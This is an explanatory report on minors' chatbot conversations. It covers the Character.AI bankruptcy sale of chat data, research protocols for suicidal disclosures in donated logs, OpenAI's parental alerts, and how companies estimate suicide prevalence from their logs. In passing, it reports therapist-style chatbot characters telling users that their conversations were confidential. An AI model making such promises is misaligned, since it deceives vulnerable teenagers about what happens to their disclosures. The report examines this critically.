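Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell or license substantially all of the company's assets. At least seven families had sued over suicides or other mental health harm that they attributed to the chatbot. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the lawsuits hastened the company's decline.

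Disney made the opening offer for part of the business, bidding $20 million to license some of the technology, with no user data. Character Technologies offered the app and its chats separately, and on 14 November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before, as the opening bidder for them. The firm would pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found no limit in the agreement on how the buyer could use the data or pass it on. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but then named it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

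The proposed sale included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The buyer would also get users' profiles and internet addresses, and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge that such chats can include details about family conflicts, medical conditions and sexual orientation, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). Any university that asked for the same records would have had to explain how it would protect them.

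### Did the privacy policy allow it?

Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of customers' data if the company's privacy policy, on the day it filed for bankruptcy, prohibited the transfer of personal information to unrelated parties. The sale must then either be consistent with that policy or go through a review, in which an independent consumer privacy ombudsman advises the court on what customers stand to lose and how to limit the loss. A company whose policy didn't prohibit such transfers can avoid the review. The Code's old-fashioned definition of personal information lists such things as names, addresses and phone numbers, and it isn't clear that it covers everything a teenager tells a chatbot playing a therapist.

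The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected on 27 October that the court could not approve a sale of customer data without an ombudsman. The "Business Transfers" clause in Character Technologies' policy allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The Trustee called the clause ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing data but not selling or transferring it. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the Trustee also pointed out that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, apparently while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted to know what the company had promised in earlier versions and how it had told users about the changes. The company replied that its policy permitted the transfer, so the court did not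 need an ombudsman.

The company had a reasonable argument, at least about the clause itself. A version of the policy from August 2025 already contained similar wording, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), so the idea of a business transfer was not new in July. But the policy also contained the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", which the states quoted against the company. A user who read both passages could not easily have worked out that her chats might be auctioned.

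At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require an ombudsman but strongly encouraged the company to consider one. The court later ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson on 18 November, 13 days before the auction scheduled for 1 December. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew where the company's training data had come from.

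### The states' objection and the auction

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia filed their objection on 20 November. They argued that state law barred the company from selling chats that contained sensitive information or that users had written as minors. The buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could pass the chats to a new owner without telling anyone. At a minimum, the states wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. They also relied on COPPA, which requires parental consent for under-13s, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

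California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the plan illegal under federal and California law, but that may be too simple. California's privacy act does not count the transfer of data in a bankruptcy as a "sale" if the buyer takes over all or part of the business and uses the data as the act allows. The states had a stronger case when they asked for enforceable limits on the buyer. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any new owner. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract included none of them.

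Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million, about two and a half times the opening offer of $10 million in cash. Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and existing users would keep their chat histories. The buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data.

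As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale, which the judge was due to consider on 7 and 8 December. If he approves it on those terms, the states will have won much of what they wanted for minors. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" (quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*). That now looks too pessimistic about accounts registered to minors, though it took dozens of attorneys general to get those accounts excluded from the sale.

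The exclusion still misses many conversations that minors wrote. Rijo (2026) noted in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the 2.1 million figure counts accounts whose users declared themselves under 18. A fourteen-year-old who claimed to be 20 is therefore counted as an adult. A user who confided in a character at 16 and is now 18 may be too. The states' objection covered chats written by users "when they were minors", a wider category than the accounts of people under 18 today.

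The sale also includes the AI models, and leaving out a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company failed to get parental consent for children under 13 and used minors' disclosures to improve its model. Jones points to earlier cases where the FTC ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022 it required this of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over information from children under 13 who used its Kurbo weight-loss app. Whether a similar remedy fits here depends on which data trained which model. The states report that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of this.

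### Promises that outlast the company

Character.AI's users received conflicting promises about privacy. In its privacy policy, the company denied selling data but allowed disclosure in a business transfer. When the Consumer Federation of America tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters, however, all five told the researcher that the conversation was confidential. One chatbot reply in the court filings reads, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A thirteen-year-old is far more likely to have believed that than to have read the clause on business transfers.

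Even a clear privacy promise binds the company that made it more firmly than it binds the next owner. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed, expected a buyer to inherit the old policy but to be able to change its practices if users agreed, perhaps in return for an incentive. The states interpreted the proposed contract as not binding the buyer to the policy at all. A court can settle the question by including the protections in the sale order, but a minor deciding what to type cannot know whether a court will do so.

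Researchers who collect minors' chats face the same problem on a smaller scale, particularly if they store the chats with a start-up or share them with a company partner. They can limit transfer in the contract and name someone with the power to enforce those limits. Deleting the chats on a fixed date is stronger protection because deleted logs can't be sold, but it also destroys the evidence. When Character Technologies announced the auction result, it gave no plan for the excluded accounts, which hold one of the largest collections of minors' conversations with companion chatbots.

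## What must happen when a log shows a child in danger?

A researcher who reads a teenager's chat log may be the first adult to learn that the teenager is thinking about suicide. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (2021) surveyed more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 17 who had self-injurious thoughts or behaviour and had received mental health treatment. Of those with suicidal thoughts, 22% had told nobody, according to a later paper, *Characterizing Silence*. *Non-disclosing youth* found that 39% of young people who had considered suicide in the past year had not told their mental health professional.

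If nobody else knows about the danger, the researcher has a strong reason to act. But the teenager may have kept quiet on purpose, for example to avoid going to hospital, and shared the log because researchers promised to keep it confidential. Researchers usually limit that promise from the start. Tanni, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes*, studied Instagram messages donated by 173 people aged 13 to 21. They warned participants in the consent form that they were mandated reporters of child abuse and would act if a minor was in impending danger. They also obtained a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, which stops lawyers from subpoenaing the messages for a lawsuit.

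### Who has to report?

Mandatory reporting laws require certain people to tell the authorities about suspected child abuse or neglect. In the United States these are mostly state laws, and they differ on who must report, so a psychologist on a research team may have a duty that a computer scientist on the same team doesn't. A suicidal message alone is not evidence of abuse, but a clinician may have other duties when a patient is in danger. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasted human therapists, who have a duty to report, with ChatGPT, which alerted nobody when a 29-year-old woman asked for help with her suicide note.

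The National Institute of Mental Health's non-binding guidance, *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, recommends consulting a lawyer who knows the state's mental health law when drafting the consent form. Even researchers with no legal duty to report must follow the safety plan that their ethics board approved. How well that plan works depends on when somebody reads the message and whether they can find its author.

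| | Live monitoring | Logs read weeks later | De-identified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a researcher can do | Contact the minor the same day | Find out how the minor is now | Alert whoever still holds the key to the names, if anyone does |
| What an ethics board is likely to want | Fixed times for checking, a clinician on call, a plan for when nobody answers | A deadline for screening, and contact details kept until it is finished | Help-line details for participants, and a good reason for making them untraceable |
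| Mandatory reporting | Binds the staff whom the law names | Binds the same staff, and old abuse may still be going on | The same staff may have nobody to name, unless the text identifies someone |

### When researchers see messages as they arrive

*Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed advice on live monitoring, based on a survey of 24 experts and a panel held afterwards. The panel agreed that a team member should check the data at least every weekday and respond within 12 hours of learning that someone is at imminent risk. Automated messages can be enough for adults at low or moderate risk, but minors should hear from a person. If a high-risk teenager doesn't answer, the team should contact a parent. The experts split evenly on whether to ask the police to check on someone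 at high risk, partly because such visits more often turn violent for people from ethnic minorities. They acknowledged that they had not discussed children and adolescents enough.

Practice varies widely. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, staff reviewed answers three times a day and contacted anyone at high risk within 15 minutes of an alert. If they got no reply, they contacted the parents. *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, a protocol for a study of adolescents who use cannabis, keeps clinicians available throughout every survey period. *SIMON* ruled out real-time responses because experts had no agreed way to judge risk and participants' phones uploaded data only over Wi-Fi. It gave participants help-line numbers instead.

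All of these studies rely on fixed questions, which makes it easy to set a threshold for an alarm. A chat log is harder to judge because a teenager who tells a chatbot playing a vampire that she wants to die may mean it or may be continuing the story.

### When they read them weeks later

Most donated logs are old by the time anyone reads them, and there are often too many to read quickly. *Unfiltered* (2025), a study of body image, drew on an archive of more than seven million Instagram messages from 195 accounts. At three seconds a message, one person working full time would need almost three years to read them all.

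Software can pick out the messages staff should read first, but it misses some. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, built a detector for risky exchanges between young people and chatbots. It missed 12% of the unsafe exchanges in the category covering self-harm, grooming and mental health, while three widely used general-purpose tools each missed more than 84%. That category includes subtle remarks by the chatbot as well as explicit talk of suicide, so the general-purpose tools would probably do better on explicit messages alone. A team that relies on any such tool needs to test it before promising families that staff will notice a crisis.

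Some research teams should expect to find a log that shows a child in danger. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) used 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents, from a project that deliberately recruited some young people who had attempted suicide. Researchers on a project like this should plan for suicidal messages and keep participants' contact details at least until they have screened every log.

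### When nobody can trace the author

Some researchers design their studies so that participants can't be traced. *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* describes a German study of suicidal thoughts that never asks for names. Nock and colleagues consider automated referrals to help acceptable in anonymous studies, since the research team can offer little else.

*Dating and Sexual Violence Research in the Schools* describes a team that took common precautions, de-identifying its survey answers and telling every student where to find help. When the researchers read students' disclosures of sexual violence, they worried that they had not done enough.

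Untraceable data are still defensible if a teenager would disclose something only when no one could identify them, and if researchers remove the identifiers before anyone reads the text. It would be much worse to find a child in danger and then destroy the key that links logs to identities, because the team would be giving up a chance to help. If a chatbot company supplies the data and keeps the key, the contract should name someone at the company whom researchers can alert and set a deadline for that person to act.

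### Sexual material in the logs

Possessing sexual images of a minor is a crime, and neither a parent's permission nor an ethics board's approval makes it legal. A teenager who exports her messages may include such an image of herself without thinking about it. Tanni and colleagues therefore told participants to delete any nude images of minors before uploading their data, and warned that the researchers would have to report such images. Reporting can hurt the young person it is meant to protect. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) cites a 2015 case in which North Carolina prosecuted a teenage couple over images they had made of themselves.

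Deleting the images protects everyone involved, but it also removes evidence of some of the worst harm. Researchers may see a chatbot's reply to a picture without knowing what the picture showed. The law on written sexual role-play is less clear than the law on images and differs between countries, so a team needs legal advice before collecting such text.

These risks also limit how researchers can analyse and share the data they keep. Tanni and colleagues banned cloud services and downloads to personal devices, and paraphrased every quotation. A team that can't use cloud services can't send messages to a commercial AI model for screening, so it has to run its own software.

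Even invented examples are hard to obtain. Yu and colleagues used AI models to write sample conversations for rare risks, but the models refused to write some of them, including ones in which a chatbot facilitates simulated child abuse. The researchers decided on ethical grounds not to write these by hand, so their training data have gaps in some of the most serious categories.

### How OpenAI alerts parents

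A chatbot company can respond much faster than most researchers because it receives each message as the user sends it. OpenAI, for example, can alert a parent, but only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a process in which software looks for signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

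OpenAI has since extended the alerts to accounts closed over violent threats or acts (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026) and to eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). When it announced the alerts about violence, OpenAI said they were not meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an alert to parents may contain a brief description of the type of concern and advice on where to get support. It does not include a transcript, and customer support won't provide one. The company warns that the alert system does not monitor in real time and may miss some dangers. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent finds out and the alerts stop.

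OpenAI's policy is to contact the authorities if it can't reach a parent and harm is imminent. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, the company acknowledges that the principles behind its rules conflict and that not everyone will agree with its choices.

### Are the alerts a good idea?

A parent can do things that a chatbot can't, such as sit with a teenager through the night, lock away medicines or drive to a hospital. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Vidhya Ramalingam, whose violence-prevention company Moonshot advised OpenAI, argues that an early warning gives families a chance to step in. Many suicidal teenagers tell nobody, so an alert may be the only warning their parents get.

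But the parent who gets the alert is sometimes the source of the danger. Suppose a girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her stepfather hits her, and his account is the one linked to hers. The alert won't include what she wrote about him, but it will give him a reason to question her or demand her phone. Leaving the transcript out protects her only if he doesn't read the chat himself.

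OpenAI's help page describes no exception for this situation. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, whereas adults can use the Trusted Contact feature to choose who hears about a suicide concern. Letting teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would reduce the risk. Reviewers would need a rule for when to contact that adult instead of the parent.

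The alerts could also drive away the teenagers they are meant to help. A boy who knows his mother may be alerted to a suicidal message can open an unlinked account or use another chatbot. When a life is at risk, alerts with human review and no transcript seem better than silence, provided teenagers know about them and have an alternative to an unsafe parent. This assumes the alerts arrive. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported tests in which expected alerts did not arrive.

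### How a promise to step in changes the data

Researchers who promise to intervene face a similar problem. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants whenever they report self-injury would defeat the purpose of a study and might discourage them from reporting it. Some adolescents in *Adolescents’ Experiences of Participating in Sensitive Research* were reluctant to disclose information because they feared researchers would pass it on.

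Soneson, Fazel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17,729 school students for *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?* and found that 46% had at least one concern about privacy, confidentiality or the use of their data. Of those, 29% (about 13% of all students) said their concerns had made their answers less accurate. Girls and gender-diverse students were more likely than boys to have concerns. Students who admitted to inaccurate answers were also more likely to skip questions about mental illness and maltreatment. The survey didn't test a promise to intervene, so these figures are only a rough guide to its effect on chats, which could be larger or smaller.

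If researchers make the promise before a live study, it can change what participants type. In data donation, the conversations already exist, so the promise can change only what participants share. The teenagers in the YouthSafe study, for example, could choose which parts of their chats to hand over.

Companies can misread their own figures for the same reason. Suppose 50 of 1,000 teenagers mention suicide to a chatbot each month. The company introduces parental alerts, and 15 of the 50 stop mentioning it. The rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, but those 15 may still have suicidal thoughts and no longer tell the chatbot. An anonymous questionnaire that triggers no alerts would help to show whether fewer teenagers were having suicidal thoughts.

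Intervening can also change the outcome a study is meant to measure. The Online Ethics Center's teaching case *Ethical Issues in Longitudinal Research with At-Risk Children and Adolescents* (1997) describes a researcher, Judy, who does nothing for distressed participants because helping might invalidate her results. This is the wrong choice when a life may be at risk. She could help a participant, record what she did, and analyse that participant's later data separately.

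### Looking after the people who read the logs

Someone has to read these messages to label them, and often it is a student. Three people, one of them an undergraduate, labelled the 3,999 real exchanges in the YouthSafe study and found 918 unsafe. Yu and colleagues warned them beforehand about the content, let them pause or withdraw at any time, and gave them contact details for counselling. Tanni and colleagues also provided mental health support and breaks.

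These are sensible precautions, but an undergraduate may not feel free to withdraw from a supervisor's project. Confidentiality also prevents readers from talking to friends about what they have seen. A team should therefore schedule breaks and regular conversations with a clinician instead of waiting for someone to ask for help. It should also tell readers what happened after they reported a child in danger, as far as confidentiality allows, so that they don't wonder whether anyone helped. NIMH advises planning support for staff in case a participant dies.

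### A protocol for one suicidal message

Suppose a sixteen-year-old donates a year of her ChatGPT conversations to a university on a Monday, with a parent's permission and her own assent. The consent form states that staff will screen the log within three working days, that they may break confidentiality if her life is at risk, and that she should not rely on the study to keep her safe. She has given the team her phone number and named a second adult she trusts. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, a research assistant finds a seven-week-old message in which the girl told the chatbot that she had chosen a day to die.

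The steps below adapt the advice of Nock and colleagues and NIMH to a donated log.

1. **10 a.m.** The assistant stops reading and phones the study's clinician. She doesn't contact the girl herself.
2. **By 11 a.m.** The clinician reads the surrounding messages and the latest ones in the log. She checks whether the message was part of a story, whether the chosen day has passed, and whether anything suggests danger at home. A cheerful chat about homework last week is not enough to close the case.
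3. **By noon.** The person who holds the key gives the clinician the girl's number. The clinician calls, explains how she knows, and asks whether the girl wants to die now, intends to act, has a plan and has the means to carry it out.
4. **If the risk is low.** They agree on a safety plan. The clinician gives her a crisis-line number, offers a referral and discusses how to involve a parent.
5. **If the risk is high.** The clinician stays on the line while she connects the girl to a crisis service. She tells the girl what she is going to tell a parent, then explains the danger to the parent without handing over the transcript. If the girl may act immediately, the clinician calls emergency services.
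6. **If the girl doesn't answer.** The clinician keeps trying and calls a parent that afternoon, well within the 12-hour limit. If the log suggests that the parent is the danger, she calls the second adult and the child-protection authorities instead. Nock and colleagues do not include this exception, but a study of private chats needs it.
7. **If there are signs of abuse.** Anyone with a legal duty to report does so that day, without investigating first.
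8. **On Thursday.** The clinician calls the girl again, the lead researcher informs the ethics board, and a colleague checks on the assistant. The girl's data stay in the study unless she withdraws them, with a note of when the team intervened.

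## What can companies learn from their own logs?

A university team can read donated logs one at a time, but a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users can't have staff read every conversation, and few users would want it to. The company can instead have a language model, the kind of AI that runs the chatbot, read the conversations and report only totals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude.

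### From a conversation to a statistic

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has stopped eating lunch and that Coach Harris weighs the swimming team every Friday. An analysis like Clio's would process her conversation in seven steps.

1. Software draws a random sample of conversations, including hers. It can give every conversation the same chance of selection, or it can sample the chatbot's replies, which gives long conversations more weight.
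2. A language model summarizes each conversation in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Hers becomes "The user asked for advice about skipping meals because of pressure in sport."
3. The model may also label the conversation. Clio can record the language, for example, or rate from 1 to 5 how concerning the conversation is. Potential self-harm is an example of a 4.
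4. Other software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups the ones that are close together. Her summary joins others about food and body image.
5. The software discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. The minimum might be 50 chats, the example given in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio.
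6. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group. A second check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private details.
7. Analysts see a title such as "Seek advice on eating and body image in sport", along with the group's share of the sample.

Tamkin and colleagues tested how well this protects privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the originals contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and to zero in the final descriptions. A model made these judgements, though it had scored 98% on a separate test with known answers. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so the expense is unlikely to stop a large company from studying its logs.

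The privacy protections can also hide serious problems. If three girls on the same team wrote about Coach Harris, a person reading their chats might realize that someone should look into his behaviour. But Clio's summaries would leave out his name, and three conversations would be too few to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

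When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company has used this to find and ban networks of spam accounts. A company may therefore know much more about rare cases than its published figures could show.

### How OpenAI's usage studies treated minors

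OpenAI has studied a much larger user base, sorting messages into a fixed list of categories instead of letting groups emerge. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT use from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered 1.5 million conversations and no researcher read users' messages. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked the chatbot to do a task in 40%. The other 11% were usually personal reflection or play.

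The study left out minors, co-author and Harvard economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025). It also left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

In 2026 OpenAI turned this work into a regular series called Signals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that software removes identifying details from each message and separates it from the user's account before a model classifies it. OpenAI then adds a little random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can reliably work out from them what any particular message contained. The first release excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and users who gave an age under 18.

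| Analysis | Sample | How it sorts chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, main analysis of use | 1 million Claude conversations from October 2024 | Groups that emerge from summaries | Claude does not admit them; no separate results |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, up to July 2025 | Fixed categories | Excluded |
| Signals, first release | 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month, July 2024 to December 2025 | Fixed categories, with noise added to the totals | Excluded if they gave an age under 18 |

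The exclusions depend on the age users report, so all three samples probably include some teenagers counted as adults. A later OpenAI analysis of accounts created up to May 2026, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, also left out users under 18. The most recent Signals release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), extends the series to September 2026 and compares users by reported age.

Signals would not measure harm even if it included teenagers. The OpenAI guide to the first release lists the detailed labels behind its categories, which include computer programming, recipes, and relationships and personal reflection. None is for self-harm or any other danger, so a message about suicide might get the same label as one about a quarrel between friends. The sample is also too small to study rare subjects. If a subject comes up in 0.05% of messages, a month's sample of 100,000 would contain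 about 50 such messages. If teenagers sent a tenth of those, researchers would have about five to study.

OpenAI could draw a separate sample of teenagers from the users of ChatGPT for Teens. The company says that since August 2026 it has automatically placed users there if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Some users will be misplaced, but the group includes most of the teenagers OpenAI knows about.

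Companies have started to publish research on minors. Aura's keystroke study came out in July 2026. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released its first report on teen use. Such reports are more informative about harm if they count risky messages and unsafe replies separately, explain how the company identified teenagers, and give the error rates of its software.

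### What does OpenAI's 0.15% mean?

In a separate analysis published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had chats containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That would be about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users the company reported in September.

The word "explicit" excludes a user who writes only that everyone would be better off without her. "Potential" means that the estimate is based on signs in a conversation, so some of the users counted may have been writing fiction or joking. The share over a whole year is probably higher.

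There is no good reason to assume that teenagers mention suicide at the same rate as users in general, so multiplying 0.15% by the number of teenagers on ChatGPT would give an estimate that looks more precise than it is.

OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable with this one. A later estimate of 0.10%, for example, could mean that fewer users were in distress, or only that the company had adopted a stricter definition. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to apply the new method to the old conversations.

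### How a good detector can give a bad estimate

Nobody can read 700 million people's conversations, so an estimate like this depends on software that flags the relevant ones. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a detector on 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The detector flags 90% of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity).

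The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 users it should flag and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which adds 9,985 false alarms. Only 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct, and it flags 1.13% of all users when the true share is 0.15%.

If the company knows how often its detector makes each kind of error, it can correct the estimate. The observed rate is made up of the real cases that the detector finds and the other users it wrongly flags:

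observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the prevalence gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.001335 / 0.89, which is 0.0015. The formula recovers the true rate of 0.15%, but only because the example supplies the exact error rates. A real company has to estimate them, and the table shows how slightly wrong estimates change the result.

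| Specificity the company assumes (truth: 99%) | Sensitivity it assumes (truth: 90%) | Corrected prevalence (truth: 0.15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 90% | 0.15% |
| 99.0% | 80% | 0.17% |
| 99.1% | 90% | 0.26% |
| 98.9% | 90% | 0.04% |
| 98.8% | 90% | Below zero |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but an error of 0.2 points in specificity can make it negative, because false alarms make up most of the observed rate. The company subtracts about 1% from 1.13%, so a small error in the 1% can be larger than what remains.

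To estimate the detector's specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, staff would have to check its decisions on about 38,000 randomly chosen users who show no signs of suicidal intent. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere between 0.04% and 0.26%. Estimating specificity to within a hundredth of a point would take about 3.8 million users, more than there are in the example. Checking the decisions would also require staff to read the chats of thousands of people who had done nothing to attract attention, which the automated system was meant to avoid.

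Error rates measured on adults may not apply to teenagers. Teenagers may set off more false alarms, for example by writing that they will literally kill themselves if there is another maths test. Suppose specificity is 98% for teenagers, but the company uses its adult figure of 99%. With the same true prevalence of 0.15%, the formula would give an estimate of about 1.27%. A newspaper could then report a crisis among teenagers based on an estimate that came mostly from misread exaggeration and slang.

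A better method is for trained staff to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. In the example, a sample of 1,000 of the 11,335 flagged users would include about 119 real cases. The company could then estimate that about 1,350 of all the flagged users are real cases, give or take 230, without knowing the specificity. Reading 1,000 people's most private conversations is still a serious intrusion, but a much smaller one than reading 38,000.

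This method doesn't find the 150 users whom the detector missed. They make up only about one in 6,600 of the unflagged users, so a random sample would have to be enormous to include many of them. Companies know that their detectors miss cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of content. When Anthropic used Clio to check its safety filters, it found that they had flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes. This is worrying for companion chatbots, where much of the conversation is role-play.

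Missing context makes detection even harder. Deming wrote in his newsletter, forklightning, that classifying messages is "an art rather than a science", partly because researchers rarely see the full context. Some people use ChatGPT in a single endless conversation that jumps between subjects. The Signals classifier receives up to ten earlier messages. A suicide detector with the same limit could miss a plan that a teenager had described 40 messages earlier.

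OpenAI's October 2025 post explains the problem of false alarms but doesn't give the detector's error rates or state whether OpenAI corrected the 0.15% for them. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the detector wrongly flagged at most about 0.15% of users, so its specificity is at least about 99.85%. That is much higher than the specificity of the detector in the example, but false alarms could still make up a large part of the total. OpenAI's estimate is useful as a rough indication of scale, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the true figure is 0.10% or 0.20%.

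### The company's advantages

Despite these problems, companies can study rare events in a way that hardly anyone else can. A survey of 1,458 teenagers, the size of Pew's, would include on average about two people from a group that makes up 0.15% of the population. A company with millions of teenage users could find thousands of them, and could compare users by age or country.

A chatbot company can also read both sides of the conversation. Aura's researchers could tell that a child had typed something about violence, but not whether the chatbot had calmed the child down or encouraged the fantasy. The company can count the risky messages and work out what share received an unsafe reply.

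A company that studies its own logs can also get up-to-date results. Companies replace their models so often that a university study of donated logs may describe a chatbot that no longer exists by the time the study is published. Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected problems soon after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's replies before and after an update and estimated that the share of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%.

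### Who decides what counts, and what to publish?

The main weakness of company research is that companies set the standard for judging their own products, as the same 65% figure shows. OpenAI defined an unsatisfactory reply as one that did not fully comply with OpenAI's own rules. It consulted clinicians about those rules, but other experts might judge the replies differently. For example, a company that treats refusals as safe could report an improvement where the practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study would see more harm.

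OpenAI also reported a 65% reduction in bad replies without giving the rate itself. A drop from 10% of replies to 3.5% is a 65% reduction, and so is a drop from 1% to 0.35%, but the first would leave ten times as many bad replies. The company did publish test scores, which show the new model complying with the rules in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

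Readers see only the results a company decides to release. Tamkin and colleagues admit that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data, and that even Anthropic's list of common uses could help its rivals. Findings about harm to minors are more sensitive because they could be used in court. Social media companies have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research on young users. A chatbot company could mislead the public without falsifying anything if it ran ten analyses and published only the three most reassuring, because outsiders wouldn't know the other seven existed.

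OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an estimate that implies a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The number is unflattering, so its release is evidence against the view that companies publish only research that makes them look good. But readers still have to trust the number, because they can't apply another definition to the same conversations or check the detector's mistakes. Publishing the definitions and error rates would help, and would not expose any user's chats.

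Even an honest company cannot see what happens after a user closes the app. Suppose a girl writes about suicide every night for three weeks and then stops. She may have found a good therapist, had her phone taken away, moved to another chatbot, or died. The log looks the same in every case, and a company that counts only conversations about suicide would record all four as an improvement.

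## What have outsiders learned from real chats?

Researchers outside the chatbot companies can't access the companies' logs, so they look for copies of the conversations elsewhere. Some record what minors type on their own phones. Others ask users to donate their chat histories, or use logs from school software and a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

### What minors typed on monitored phones

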